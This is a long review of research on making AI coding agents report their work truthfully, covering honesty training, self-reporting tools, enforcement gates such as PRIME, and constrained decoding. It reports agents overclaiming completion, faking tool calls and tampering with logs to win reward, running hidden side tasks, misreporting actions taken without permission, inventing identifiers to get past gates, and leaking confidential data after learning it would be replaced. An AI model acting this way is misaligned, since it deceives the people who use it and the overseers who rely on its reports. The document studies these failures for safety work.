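A much weaker model, Qwen3.5-4B, failed all three of its runs on an earlier version of the task, but its reports were honest. By default, the total reward is 1 only if every part is 1, so an honest report on bad code earns zero, the same as a dishonest one. Ghosh releases the parts separately so that developers can give partial credit for honesty, and they would probably need to do this to train a model on report accuracy. The results so far come from testing existing models, not from training one on this reward. The check also covers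 only a fixed line in the report, so the agent could misdescribe everything else without losing any reward.

Reinforcement learning often gives a whole run a single score. If an agent does excellent work but includes one false sentence in its report, a high score reinforces the false sentence along with the work, even if the grader had the full log. Scoring the report separately from the work avoids this.

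Giving the grader the log also gives a reward-seeking agent a reason to tamper with the log. Smyth and colleagues cite an investigation by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, into a 2026 incident. OpenAI's agents had hacked into the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR found that agents that expected the scorer to inspect their records tried ways of altering them, and that at least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts contained clear evidence of faked tool calls.

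Even with an authentic log, a report can be difficult to grade. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026), overstatements of success make up 69.3% of the unfaithful claims studied. In one case, an agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests, uploaded the result and reported "Done". But it had uploaded the work to a new branch in the main repository, and the pull request it was supposed to update was tracking a branch in the contributor's own copy. A grader that looked for failed commands could easily have accepted this report, because rejecting it required knowing where the user wanted the work to go.

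### Fine-tuning on admissions of error

Developers can also train a model to imitate examples of honest admissions. Li, Phuong and Tan (2025) did this in *Spilling the Beans* with only 770 short conversations. In each one, the assistant answers a school-level factual question, correctly half the time and wrongly the other half. The user then asks whether the answer was true, and the assistant responds honestly.

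The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on these conversations and gave it much longer tasks with a secret objective, such as booking flights only with one expensive airline. They told it to keep the objective confidential, then asked it afterwards whether it had one. The original model always denied it. The fine-tuned model admitted it almost every time, and falsely confessed in at most 1% of runs without a secret objective. Its answers scored 0.98 on F1, a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms, compared with 0 for the original model.

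Training a model to admit mistakes about school subjects also led it to admit secret instructions. This is surprising, and it is some of the best evidence that honesty training can generalise. It is weaker evidence about reports of actions, because the model revealed what it had been instructed to do, whether or not it had succeeded, and the instructions were still in its context. Recalling which of 40 files it had opened is a different task. The training also left the misconduct unchanged, and the model confessed only when asked, so an agent could still give a misleading report to a user who has no reason to ask a follow-up question.

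### Training agents to flag their own misconduct

Lee, Chen and Korbak (2026), in *Training agents to self-report misbehavior*, removed the need to ask. They gave agents a tool called `report_scheming()` and trained them to call it while misbehaving. The training had three steps:

1. The researchers ran agents in 45 synthetic environments, with instructions to pursue a hidden side task alongside the user's task. After filtering, this produced about 400 pairs of contrasting runs for each model.
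2. A labeller that knew the side task identified every tool call that contributed to it, and the researchers inserted a call to the reporting tool next to each one.
3. They fine-tuned the model on the edited runs.

The main measure was the rate of undetected successful attacks, the probability that the agent completes the side task multiplied by the probability that nobody detects it. Across 15 test environments not used in training, this rate fell from 56% to 6% for GPT-4.1, from 33% to 14% for GPT-4.1 mini and from 41% to 9% for Gemini 2.0 Flash. The agents still carried out the side tasks, but now usually reported themselves. They almost never raised false alarms in innocent runs.

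Teaching the agent the small additional habit of self-reporting disrupted its other behaviour less than trying to change that behaviour more broadly. When GPT-4.1 was instead trained to ignore hidden side tasks, it also learned to ignore legitimate instructions, and its compliance with harmless ones fell from 97% to 4%. The self-reporting version did not have this problem, and its scores on seven general tests barely changed.

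The habit also carried over to misconduct that nobody had requested. In one scenario, an agent managing a company's email discovered that an executive wanted to replace it. The agent leaked confidential information to a competitor and called the reporting tool as it did so. However, prompts optimised against the training weakened the habit, which was most robust when combined with a separate monitor.

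The main limitation for ordinary overclaims is that the misconduct in the training runs is a secret task, which a labeller can point to. An agent that skips nine files because the review is tedious has no secret task, and there may be no single tool call to flag. Developers would need training runs in which the agent leaves work undone without saying so, and they would need to apply the training signal at the point where it writes the report. OpenAI's confessions training, which Lee and colleagues describe as rewarding a later confession independently of the main answer, is closer to this in form.

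Because the flag is a tool call, the harness can record it, alert a person or stop the run without interpreting what the agent wrote. Whether the agent raises the flag still depends entirely on training.

### How strong the case for training is

The main argument for training is that it could cover many kinds of report without developers having to design a schema for each. An honest model could be as careful about "the bug is fixed" as about "212 tests ran", and could volunteer the nine unread files. Most of the work and computation also happens before deployment. Self-reporting, for instance, doesn't require a second model to watch the agent.

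However, the experiments have tested only parts of this range. Models have learned to decline hard mathematics problems, admit factual mistakes, reveal secret instructions and flag covert side tasks. Training on some of these behaviors has improved others, which makes broader honesty more plausible but does not establish that a model trained on any of them will accurately describe how much of a long job it completed.

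The GPT-5.6 models provide a test of that kind. Even after OpenAI's remedy for o3, their reports disclosed the gap in only 14 of 219 incomplete OverclaimBench runs and misled the reader in the other 93.6%. Smyth and colleagues conclude that a narrow correction is unlikely to be enough, because the pressure to appear finished is present throughout the later stages of training. They also cite a 2025 finding by MacDiarmid and colleagues that standard safety training removed the bad effects of learned cheating in chat-like tests but not in agentic ones.

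OpenAI's remedy may still have worked well on the problem it targeted. It rewarded admissions on tasks that no agent could finish, while the reviews in OverclaimBench were long but feasible. The models might also have done even worse without the remedy, but there is no version of GPT-5.6 without it to compare with.

This reply defends the remedy well but weakens the argument from breadth. If training on impossible tasks doesn't carry over to tedious ones, developers have to anticipate the situations in which agents are likely to misreport, much as the designer of an external check has to anticipate the claims agents will make. The result is therefore evidence against relying on a few narrow exercises to produce general honesty, but much weaker evidence against training that scores the accuracy of reports across many kinds of work.

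Another approach is to reduce the misconduct that an agent might hide. OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 was more likely than GPT-5.5 to go beyond the user's intent in coding tasks, so the newer model may have more to disclose. *The Agent Knew* (Fayyazi, Kamal and Pedram, October 2026) found that preventing unauthorised actions cut false reports about them more reliably than steering the model towards honesty afterwards.

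A fairer test of training would train two copies of the same model on the same varied, tedious work. The grader would score one copy only on the work, and the other also on whether its report matched the log. Comparing their reports on unfamiliar tasks, including some with no sign of a grader, would show how far the honesty extends beyond the training conditions.

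## What a guarantee of true reports requires

Even after very successful honesty training, a model would still misreport its work in a small percentage of cases. Architectural enforcement is meant to guarantee that certain false claims never reach the user, whatever the model does. That guarantee is much stronger, but it depends on several conditions outside the model, any of which can fail.

### Error rates and guarantees

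Small error rates add up over a long report. If each claim has a 2% chance of being false and the errors are independent, a report of 20 claims contains at least one falsehood with probability

1 − 0.98²⁰ ≈ 0.33

or about one report in three. For a message with four claims, roughly the average that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found, the figure is about 8%. To bring the risk for a 20-claim report down to 1%, training would have to cut the error rate per claim to about 0.05%, or one in 2,000.

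Errors in real reports are probably not independent. An agent that left nine files unread may make several false claims because of that omission, which concentrates the errors in fewer reports. If every report were either entirely true or entirely false, only 2% of reports would contain a falsehood. A 2% error rate per claim could therefore mean that anywhere from one report in fifty to one in three contains a falsehood.

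An average also depends on the mix of situations it covers. The later version of o3 that Højmark and colleagues tested broke its promise far more often when it believed the grader rewarded completion, so someone who knew only its average rate could not tell how it would behave on a particular job.

Testing alone cannot guarantee that an agent's reports are always true. If an agent makes no false claims in 480 tests, its true error rate could still be as high as about 0.6%, by the usual rule of dividing three by the number of tests. *Phantom Merge* (2026), a study of agents that choose one option but tell the user about another, similarly warns that when a method left no errors in its sample, the calculated confidence interval could shrink to exactly zero, which does not establish that the risk is zero.

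It also matters why a test found no errors. Yin (2026), in *The Same Zero*, compared defences against malicious text meant to hijack an agent. One was an instruction in the prompt to ignore commands in outside content, and another was a gate that blocked risky tool calls unless the platform had recorded a confirmation from the user. Both reduced successful attacks to zero, even when the attacker adapted to them. But the model behind the gate proposed the harmful call in 53.3% of the adaptive attacks, and the gate blocked it every time. With the prompt alone, the model proposed the call in 36.7% of them, and the attacks failed only because the model did not follow through. A different model or a cleverer attack could therefore defeat the prompt, while the gate would fail only if someone could forge a confirmation.

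### The argument for enforcement

The case for guaranteeing true reports through enforcement rests on four premises:

1. Every action that matters to the report passes through the harness.
2. The log records those actions and their results correctly.
3. The rules that link log entries to claims are correct.
4. The user sees only claims that the rules allow.

If all four are true, every claim the user sees is true, whatever the model does. The guarantee still depends on the trusted components, which are the harness, the tools, the rules and the display. These must work correctly, and the agent must not control them.

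David, Guarnieri and Gervais (2026), in *Alignment Contracts for Agentic Security Systems*, prove a result of this form for agents that probe websites for security holes. A contract specifies which sites the agent may contact, which actions it may take, how many requests it may make and where it may send its findings. A monitor checks each proposed action against the contract and the actions it has already allowed. For every finite sequence P of proposed actions, the sequence that actually takes place, Run(P), satisfies the contract C:

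Run(P) ⊨ C

The proof goes one action at a time. An empty sequence breaks no rule. The monitor then either denies the next action, which changes nothing, or allows it because it passed the check. Since P can be any sequence, the result holds even if an attacker has taken over the model. The researchers checked the proof in Lean, a proof-checking language, but stress that Lean verifies the reasoning, not whether a deployed monitor sees every action.

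As *Kairos* (2026) explains, a monitor that can only release or refuse an action can enforce only safety properties, which are rules whose violation is visible from the events so far. It can block a report that says all tests passed when they did not, but it can't ensure that the agent eventually tells the user about every important problem. The monitor can prevent some omissions, for example by refusing a report that lacks a list of unread files, but only if someone specified in advance that the report must include that information.

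### How PRIME authorises a conclusion

Khosravi and Huo (2026), in *PRIME*, work out the argument exactly for a narrower job, checking whether a record meets an organisation's requirements. In their example, a company accepts a report of a software vulnerability for investigation if it has a description and either a link to a published advisory or both a severity rating and an advisory that a curator has reviewed. An agent that finds the curator's review missing might accept the report anyway, or give up before checking the link.

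PRIME breaks the requirements into yes-or-no conditions and uses three terms:

- The **ledger** holds the results of the checks. It marks each condition as unknown, established true or established false.
- An **evidence route** is a set of conditions that together justify a conclusion. A conclusion may have several routes, and completing any one of them is enough.
- An **authorised conclusion** is one for which the ledger completes a route, either to that conclusion or to a stronger one.

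A person or a model writes the routes before the review begins. The runtime, a program separate from the agent, then stores a digital fingerprint of the routes so that nobody can relax the requirements after a check fails. The agent chooses which checks to run, and the runtime runs them and updates the ledger. When the agent asks to report a conclusion, the runtime blocks the report unless the ledger authorises it.

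In the 40-file review, the route to "the agent opened all 40 files" would have 40 conditions, one for each file. If the agent had opened only 31, nine conditions would still be unknown and the runtime would block the claim. It could authorise "the agent opened at least 30 files", but only if someone had defined that conclusion beforehand.

Khosravi and Huo prove that nothing the agent does can make PRIME output an unauthorised conclusion. The runtime can output a conclusion only by accepting the agent's request, which requires authorisation, or by reporting the strongest authorised conclusion when checking ends. Neither depends on which model is running, what its prompt says or when it stops.

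Authorised does not mean true, however. The ledger may contain a wrong value, or a route may demand too little. A second theorem limits the resulting error:

P(user sees an unjustified conclusion) ≤ P(wrong rules) + P(wrong observation)

The full formula has two more terms, for failures of the gate and of the program that words the answer, but both are zero by the first theorem. If the rules went wrong in 1% of cases and a wrong observation entered the ledger in 2%, users would see an unjustified conclusion in at most 3% of cases.

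So the guarantee that holds in every run covers only authorisation, and reports are true at some rate, as with a trained model. This rate is still more useful than a trained model's because Khosravi and Huo have traced it to two sources that developers can test separately, by comparing the rules with what the organisation intended and the observations with the world.

### Actions the harness does not see

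PRIME's agents only read fixed records through a few known tools, so the runtime can easily see everything relevant. A coding agent with terminal access is much harder to follow. *Tether* (2026), which proposes a monitor for such agents, observes that earlier monitors assume structured calls with known meanings and explicit targets. A terminal command may have neither. A single command can start a script that opens fifty files and edits one, and the log may record only that the script ran.

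The monitor also has to be placed where it can see the information a rule depends on. David and colleagues note that a monitor in the operating system can see which site an agent contacts, but encryption hides whether the request is the kind that reads data or the kind that changes it. A rule against changing data would therefore need a monitor that sees the request before encryption.

The harm from a gap in the log depends on the claim being checked. If the entry for an opened file is missing, a gate will reject the true statement "I opened the file", which is a nuisance but misleads nobody. A missing entry for an edit is more serious, because the gate may accept the false statement "I did not modify the config". PRIME reduces this danger by keeping "unknown" separate from "false", so a missing record does not by itself establish that nothing happened.

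### Errors in the record

A complete log can still be misleading. *Reason Less, Verify More* (Reddy, Challaram and Basu, 2026) examines cases in which an agent makes a change that policy forbids and receives no error. The log correctly shows a successful call but doesn't mark the change as forbidden. A checker that treats the absence of errors as proof of a sound result would then support a false report.

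Scores can be wrong too. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) regrades the work and compares the agent's claim of success with the new grade instead of the recorded score. Otherwise, a true claim of success would look false whenever the original grader had mistakenly failed the work. Records can also be deliberately tampered with. Yin cites results for a confirmation-based gate that stopped every attack when its records were intact, but let 8.8% of attacks succeed when 10% of the confirmations were forged.

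The record is weakest where creating it requires judgement. Khosravi and Huo tested this on 240 tasks in which a model had to read text and judge, for example, whether a clinical trial was restricted to adults. The model recorded its answer with a quotation as evidence. The runtime could confirm that the quotation appeared in the text, but not that it supported the answer.

PRIME reported an unjustified conclusion on 4.6% of these tasks, about the same as the 4.2% for an agent with no gate. All 11 unjustified conclusions relied on at least one wrong judgement that the runtime had accepted as evidence. The theorem still held, since the ledger authorised every conclusion, but the gate no longer protected the user from the model's mistakes.

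The agent's behaviour also affected the error rate. A version of PRIME that did not direct the agent to further checks accepted 151 judgements, and 1.7% of its tasks ended in an unjustified conclusion. With directions, the agent made more judgements and the runtime accepted 298, about a tenth of them wrong. A guarantee that holds "whatever the model does" therefore gives limited assurance when the model also supplies some of the evidence.

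Asking the model for each judgement twice considerably reduced unjustified conclusions, to 0.8%. The runtime put the same question to the same model in a fresh context that contained only the condition and the source text, and accepted the judgement only if the two answers agreed. The check added 1.2 model calls per task and caused a small drop in useful conclusions. Of the 65 judgements it rejected, 46 were correct.

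This result fits with *Architecting Secure AI Agents* (2026), which argues that structure is valuable even when models or people must make some of the decisions, because it gives them narrow questions and limited choices. Structure doesn't restore the guarantee, though, because a model can make the same mistake twice.

Another option is to calculate with the uncertainty. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (2026) criticises monitors that turn a probability into a yes or no at some threshold, and instead computes an upper limit on the risk over a whole run. The guarantee is then that the chance of a violation is at most x. This guarantee can be weak on a long job. With 20 uncertain judgements and a 2% risk in each, the simplest limit, the sum of the risks, is 40%.

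### Errors in the rules

A gate enforces a bad rule as reliably as a good one. Khosravi and Huo saw this when they applied PRIME to a US regulation on reporting the results of clinical trials. A language model, Qwen2.5-32B, wrote candidate rules from the text of the regulation. The rules could be used to infer from a trial's registry entry that the trial had to report results, that the results were due, or that they were submitted late. The researchers selected one set of rules using 600 registrations and tested it on 1,999 others, with an independent tracker as the reference.

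The rules produced too strong a conclusion for 70 of the 1,999 trials, or 3.5%. In 55 of those, the sponsor had filed a certification. The regulation allows some certifications to extend the deadline, but the rules omitted this provision.

On the 600 registrations also given to agents, full PRIME reached too strong a conclusion in 3.2% of cases, while an agent that saw the same rules but had no gate never did. The ungated agent avoided the faulty part of the rules because it usually stopped at the weakest conclusion, not because it interpreted the law better. It therefore scored lower for useful conclusions, 31.2 against PRIME's 47.7. PRIME completed the checks, so it reached the faulty part more often.

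The test could not expose every fault. The rules also omitted an exemption for early-stage trials, but the test included only trials that the tracker follows, so claiming that an exempt trial had to report would not have counted as an error. A deployed system could enforce a mistake like this for a long time before anyone noticed.

Checking that rules are well formed does little to prevent such mistakes. The model wrote 18 candidates over two rounds, and 17 were valid programs. Yet the best from the first round agreed with the tracker on only 42.0% of the validation cases, and the revision that the researchers finally selected agreed on 71.0%. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi et al., 2026), a review of 38 studies, reports a similar gap. When GPT-4o translated descriptions of planning problems into a formal language, 96.1% of the translations were well formed but only 24.8% were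 correct. This result comes from one benchmark and an older model, and the review gives it the lowest grade of certainty. The difficulty is general, though, because a checker can автоматically test a rule against its grammar but can't tell whether the rule matches someone's intention without knowing that intention.

People can also disagree about what should count as evidence. *Veritas* (2026) describes two programs that check whether an agent verified a customer's identity before applying for a credit card on the customer's behalf. One looks for a new entry in the database's verification history. The other accepts a conversation in which the agent asks for identity details and the customer supplies them. To compare them, the researchers took a successful run and removed the call that recorded the verification, leaving the conversation unchanged. The benchmark's official check rejected the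 edited run, though a rule based on conversation would accept it. Either rule could be reasonable, but "identity verified" in a report means something different under each.

Even an authentic log entry can support a false claim if the rule checks only that entry. Fayyazi and colleagues found that agents sometimes act without permission and then request permission as if they had not yet acted. When the request is refused, the agent reports that "permission was denied, so I could not complete it". The log does contain the refusal, but the action had already succeeded. Reports were false after 70% of the violations that included such a request, compared with 8% of the others. A rule that accepts "I could not complete it" whenever the log contains a refusal would allow the false report. A correct rule would also check for an earlier successful call.

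Rules also have difficulty with missing records. In a separate test on 319 trials, PRIME concluded that results were late for 73 of the 86 trials whose results were filed late, but for none of the 80 whose results were never filed, because it could not establish lateness without a submission date. The tracker treats a missing entry as proof that nobody submitted results. An organisation could add that inference to its rules, but it would then rely on the registry to show every submission.

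### What the user sees

A gate is useful only if the agent cannot get around it in the text of the report. So PRIME doesn't let the model write the final answer, and instead fills in one of 13 fixed templates. The gaps in these templates accept only identifiers, numbers, dates or short quotations made up of a restricted set of characters. Khosravi and Huo tried nine ways of strengthening the wording and eight ways of inserting a forged finding, and the program stopped them all. The main experiments scored PRIME's structured output directly, so they did not test how well users understood the templates.

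Ordinary agents write their reports freely, so the premise doesn't hold for them. Khosravi and Huo also tested an adaptation of ResearchLoop, a system whose official report includes only claims that have passed its gates. The official reports contained no unjustified conclusions, but in 14.4% of runs, the agent's own closing report claimed more than the gates had allowed. If a product displayed both reports, the user would have to work out which one to believe. Restricting the format of the model's answers is one way to close this gap.

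Gates on actions can cause false reports. Suppose a monitor holds an email for approval and later refuses it. An agent that never learns of the refusal will tell the user that it sent the email. *Kairos* therefore requires the monitor to tell the agent whenever it refuses a held action.

PRIME's display also reveals some omissions. Beside the authorised findings, it lists the stronger conclusions it could not establish and the checks each still lacks. For the 40-file review, the user would see that the agent had not opened nine files, whether or not the agent mentioned them.

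### Telling an agent the rules and enforcing them

Instead of using a gate, a designer can show the agent its rules and its record and trust it to follow the rules. Khosravi and Huo compared the two approaches on 480 tasks built from public records on software vulnerabilities, clinical trials, drug recalls and company finances. Each task had three possible conclusions of increasing strength and a limit of 20 tool requests. The main agent ran on Qwen2.5-32B. It scored 33.3, 66.7 or 100 on each task, depending on the strongest justified conclusion it reported, and zero if it reported none.

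| Set-up | Unjustified conclusions | Reported without the necessary checks | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent with the task and tools only | 13.0% | 56.9% | 17.9 |
| Agent also shown the rules and its ledger | 26.7% | 28.3% | 38.0 |
| Gate alone | 0% | 0% | 30.1 |
| Gate with guidance | 0% | 0% | 45.5 |
| Gate with guidance and completion | 0% | 0% | 59.2 |

Telling the agent more doubled the share of tasks with an unjustified conclusion. Much of the increase came from the informed agent answering more often. On tasks that supported a conclusion, it reported one 99.0% of the time, compared with 59.0% for the uninformed agent. Its conclusions were also no more reliable. About 27% were unjustified, and the published figures imply that the uninformed agent's rate was no higher.

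The information made the agent much less likely to report a conclusion without the necessary checks, and its score more than doubled. Yet it also reported 67 conclusions for which it could see a failed check on every route in its own ledger. These are overclaims in the strict sense. Fayyazi and colleagues had a similar result when they inserted the true activity log just before the report. Among agents that had asked for permission after acting, false reports fell only from 80% to 71%.

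The theorems guaranteed the zeros in the table before the experiment began, because the benchmark used PRIME's rules as its standard of correctness and its checks always returned the right values. The informative results are how often an agent without a gate goes wrong and how much useful work is lost when a gate is added. Even the error rates without a gate reflect a deliberately difficult mix of tasks, because the researchers had altered a requirement in 199 of the 480 tasks so that the record could not meet it.

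The pattern was similar for two other models. Without a gate, gpt-oss-20b reported unjustified conclusions on 17.7% of tasks and Mistral-Small-24B on 19.4%. A small model, Qwen2.5-7B, did so on only 0.4%, but it hardly ever reported anything.

Information has worked better in other studies. In *Failure-Transparent Agents* (2026), six models wrote 3,600 responses after a tool had failed. With ordinary instructions, 22.8% falsely reported success. An instruction to be transparent reduced this to 9.3%, and a required format with separate fields for status, evidence, limitations and next action reduced it to 0.8%. The responses also became more useful. The format probably helped because it required the models to address the failure directly when they reported, whereas PRIME's informed agent had to apply a set of logical conditions. A rate of 0.8% would be good enough for many purposes, but a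 company that received 10,000 such responses could still expect about 80 false reports of success, and nothing would distinguish them from the rest.

### What refusal costs

With the gate alone, the agent scored 30.1, below the 38.0 that the informed agent scored without a gate. The gated agent did no better than the same model answering without tools, which scored 30.3 even though 42.1% of its answers were unjustified. The gated agent tended to stop at the first conclusion the runtime would allow, even when a few more checks would have justified a stronger one.

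With guidance, the runtime shows the agent the strongest conclusion it can still reach and the checks that conclusion requires. It also holds back weaker reports and reminds an agent that tries to stop early. This raised the score to 45.5. With completion, the runtime carries out the remaining checks itself, which raised the score to 59.2 and required less than one extra check per task on average. A higher score was not possible on these tasks because many of the records did not support the strongest conclusion.

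Checking the answer only after the agent has finished would not have done as well. Khosravi and Huo calculated that a perfect checker with unlimited retries would have scored 43.5. Retrying changes what the agent says, but it doesn't supply the evidence that the agent never gathered and would need for a stronger conclusion.

Allowing partial conclusions also proved important. When the gate accepted only the strongest conclusion, the score fell to 8.1 and the agent reported a conclusion on just 9.8% of the tasks that supported one. Similarly, a gate for the 40-file review that accepted only "I reviewed all 40 files" would reject an accurate account of the 31. *Phantom Merge* reports an extreme case, in which a method removed all the errors it was meant to catch by removing nearly all the claims.

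Studies disagree about how gates on actions affect task completion. Dantas and colleagues describe a study in which a system blocked up to 94% of unsafe actions, yet in most settings agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly. Blocked agents kept inventing customer identifiers to get past the checks. Reddy and colleagues found that a gate could raise the success rate, because it stopped forbidden changes that would have made the task impossible to finish. Each finding comes from a single study, so neither supports a general estimate. The effect probably depends on whether the agent has a legitimate way to continue after being blocked, which PRIME's guidance supplies.

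A simple script with no language model matched PRIME's best score of 59.2 on the 480 tasks. An agent adds little when a program is given the location of every piece of evidence and can check it exactly. The agent helped when the location of the evidence was uncertain and the budget was tight, scoring 51.5 against 40.3 for a script that tried the possible locations in order. Agents are most useful on jobs that nobody can fully specify in advance, and the premises about records and rules are hardest to satisfy on those jobs.

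### The missing comparison with honesty training

These experiments compare informing an agent with restraining it. Khosravi and Huo did not train any model to report honestly, and they used fairly small models of at most 32 billion parameters. A frontier model with good honesty training might have made far fewer unjustified claims without a gate. No published study appears to have compared honesty training with enforcement on the same agents and tasks.

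The closest comparison between enforcement and learned honesty comes from Fayyazi and colleagues, who found that preventing a violation worked better than steering the report towards honesty afterwards. They monitored the model's internal activations for signs of an unauthorised action and intervened before it took place. Across three families of models, the rate of violations that the agent then misreported fell from 10% to 1%. But steering alters a model's activations while it runs, rather than training it to be honest. The preventive method was not a guarantee either, because its statistical detector missed between 2% and 16% of violations, depending on the model.

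Research on prompt injection, the hijacking of agents by malicious text, offers a better test design. *AgentDyn* (2026) tests ten defences on the same benchmark, including some that rely on safety training and some that restrict the agent's actions from outside. It measures how often attacks succeed and how much useful work the agent still completes. A similar test of reports would need to score claims covered by the rules separately from other claims, because a gate has no effect on a claim that no rule covers.

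## Constrained decoding and typed action formats

PRIME fills in fixed templates to stop the model from rewording its conclusions. A less drastic method lets the model write the report but restricts which tokens it can use. Tokens are the words and word fragments that a model produces one at a time.

### How token masking works

At each step, a language model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next, and the software running the model picks one. Constrained decoding applies a filter, called a mask, before the pick. A grammar, which is a set of rules defining the valid texts, determines which tokens could come next. The software sets the probability of every other token to zero and rescales the rest so that they add up to one:

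p′(t) = p(t) / Z if the grammar allows token t, and 0 otherwise

Here Z is the total probability the model gave to the allowed tokens. If Z is 0.5, the probability of each allowed token doubles.

The method requires access to the model's probabilities. *Grammar-Constrained Decoding for Structured NLP Tasks without Finetuning* (2023) noted that commercial services did not provide this access, so developers could not use the method with those services' models. OpenAI built masking into its own interface in August 2024, and Anthropic's *Structured outputs on the Claude Developer Platform* (2025) announced a beta version for its interface in November 2025.

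Developers supply the rules as a JSON schema. JSON is a text format made up of named fields, and a schema lists the fields and the values each can take. A schema for the 40-file review might be:

```json
{
  "type": "object",
  "properties": {
    "files_opened": {"type": "integer"},
    "test_status": {"enum": ["passed", "failed", "not run"]}
  },
  "required": ["files_opened", "test_status"],
  "additionalProperties": false
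}
```

OpenAI's *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* (2024) explains how the company converts a schema into a grammar and recomputes the valid tokens after each token the model writes. With this schema, the output must start with an opening brace. Once the model reaches the value of `test_status`, it can only write one of the three listed values.

Strict tool calling applies the same mask to tool calls. In an example from Anthropic's *Strict tool use*, a booking tool needs the number of passengers as an integer. Without the mask, the model might supply "two", but with `strict: true` it must supply an integer. Developers can use this for reports by giving the agent a `submit_report` tool with the schema above and ending the run only when the agent calls it.

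### Correct form and true content

OpenAI used both training and enforcement to make outputs follow the required format. A version of GPT-4o trained to follow complicated schemas scored 93% on the company's benchmark, and masking invalid tokens during decoding raised the score to 100%.

The guarantee has a few exceptions. Anthropic's *Structured outputs*, the current documentation for Claude, warns that the output may not match the schema if the model refuses a request or reaches its length limit. Claude may also change the capitalisation of a value listed in the schema without returning an error. Ted Sanders of OpenAI, quoted by the blogger Simon Willison, describes a rarer failure in which a confused model keeps writing valid output until it reaches the limit, without closing the object.

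A report that fits the schema can still be false. Suppose all 212 tests pass in one run and three fail in another. The schema must allow "passed" so that the first agent can report truthfully, but the second agent uses the same schema, so it can write "passed" too. The mask depends only on the grammar and the text written so far, and a grammar that the developer set before the run contains no information about the test results.

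### Schemas that force a false report

A schema can also make a true report impossible. Suppose the model gives "passed" a probability of 0.90, "failed" 0.08 and "not run" 0.02. If the schema omits "not run", Z is 0.98, and the other two become

0.90 / 0.98 ≈ 0.918 and 0.08 / 0.98 ≈ 0.082

If the tests never ran, both remaining values are false, so the agent must misreport. The omission looks harmless because the numbers barely change.

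The change is largest for an honest model. If the model assigned probabilities of 0.97 to "not run", 0.02 to "passed" and 0.01 to "failed", the mask would make it report "passed" two times in three. The finished report would look normal. However, Z would be 0.03, and software that recorded it could flag the field for someone to check.

*PhantomFill* (Usman, 2026) tested how models respond to forms they can't fill in truthfully. The study showed 13 models social media posts with the number of likes and replies but no reply text, and asked how people were reacting. The models answered in free text, in a JSON form that let them choose "insufficient evidence" or leave the field blank, or in a form that required an answer. The table shows how often they invented a reaction.

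| Model | Free text | Form with a way out | Form without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 2% | 0% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0% | 9% | 13% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 55% | 58% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98% | 90% | 90% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 88% | 60% | 100% |
| Gemma 4 e4B | 65% | 92% | 100% |
| Seven other open-weight models | 82–100% | 98–100% | 100% |

GPT-5.5 went from being almost completely honest to constantly inventing information when the form didn't allow a truthful answer. Haiku invented nothing. It ignored the form and explained in prose why it couldn't fill it in, and Opus usually refused too. They could do this because Usman gave the commercial models the form as an instruction and didn't enforce it with a mask, which would normally prevent such a reply.

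Usman concludes that the form itself causes invention, but the evidence comes largely from GPT-5.5. Sonnet and most of the open-weight models usually invented a reaction in free text too, so the form can't explain much of their behaviour. The task also differs from an agent's report, since an agent usually has some record of its work in its context.

A mask can prevent a model from doing the work its report describes. In *Constraint Tax in Open-Weight LLMs*, Li, Zhang and Lv (2026) gave models search tasks and required the output to match a JSON schema. Six open-weight models used their tools in every trial without the schema and in none with it. The mask blocked the tokens that begin a tool call, but the models still returned valid JSON, and one filled in a field about a company's background with "Simulated Web Search Results".

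Fine-tuning on as many as 6,000 examples made no difference, because the mask takes effect after the model has calculated its probabilities. Letting the model use its tools first and applying the schema only to the final answer restored tool use in every trial, but it required another model call. Anthropic's interface avoids the conflict because its output grammar doesn't apply to tool calls.

### The values a status field needs

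The worked example leads to a general rule. Whatever the model's honesty,

P(false status) ≥ P(no available value is true)

If an agent does not run the tests in 5% of runs and the schema offers only "passed" and "failed", at least 5% of the completed status fields will be false. Adding a "not run" value can lower this figure, but honesty training cannot.

A status field for tests needs more values than "passed", "failed" and "not run". The test program might crash after 150 of the 212 tests, or the harness might remove the result from the model's context when it summarises older messages. Every status field therefore needs values for failure, partial work and unknown results.

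A blank field is a poor substitute for these values. *ExtractBench* (2026), a test of how well models extract data from documents, distinguishes a field that is explicitly empty from one that is absent. In an agent's report, an empty list of unread files could mean that the agent read them all or that it never checked.

Some common practices conflict with the rule. A prompt in *SO-Bench* (2025), which tests structured answers about images, tells the model to use the first listed value for a required field it can't determine, unless the schema gives a default. An agent that followed this instruction with the schema above would report "passed" whenever it didn't know. Anthropic limits the number of optional fields and the number of fields that accept more than one type, such as a number or a blank. It suggests making fields required where possible and having Claude supply a default. Developers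 can follow that advice safely by adding "unknown" to the listed values, which doesn't count towards either limit.

Including the right value in the schema makes an honest answer possible, but the model's training largely determines whether it gives one. The model in the worked example gives "not run" a probability of only 0.02, so it would still misreport an unrun test suite 98% of the time. Usman found the same problem when he ran five open-weight models under a real mask that allowed "insufficient evidence" or a blank. In about 200 trials, they never used either for the public's mood, themes or quotations. They used "insufficient evidence" 12 times for the level of controversy, after inventing everything else.

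### Filling the field from the log

The harness can remove that choice because it has the log. In the 40-file run, it could write "31" and "failed" into the fields itself, or it could build a schema just before the report that permits only those values. With that schema, "passed" would have a probability of zero, so the agent could not make that false claim in the field.

When only one value is possible, the two designs give the same result. *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* (2026) explains that if only one next token is valid, constrained decoding produces it, however low the probability the model assigned to it. The harness is then the source of the report, and having the model copy the value just uses extra compute.

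A grammar built from the log is more useful when the model has a real choice. If the agent must name the file that contains a bug, the harness can limit the answer to the 31 files the agent opened. The agent may still choose the wrong file, but it can't name any of the nine it never opened.

*Constrained Tagging for Span Labeling* (2026) uses a similar constraint to label passages of text. The model's answer must reproduce the input exactly, so it can't alter the passages it labels. The guarantee holds only if the model finishes its reasoning, because otherwise it gives no answer.

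This method has practical drawbacks for reports because nearly every run would need a new schema. Claude's interface takes extra time to compile each one, and compilation times out after 180 seconds. Changing the schema also invalidates the prompt cache, which stores earlier processing of the conversation, so the service may have to process a long run again.

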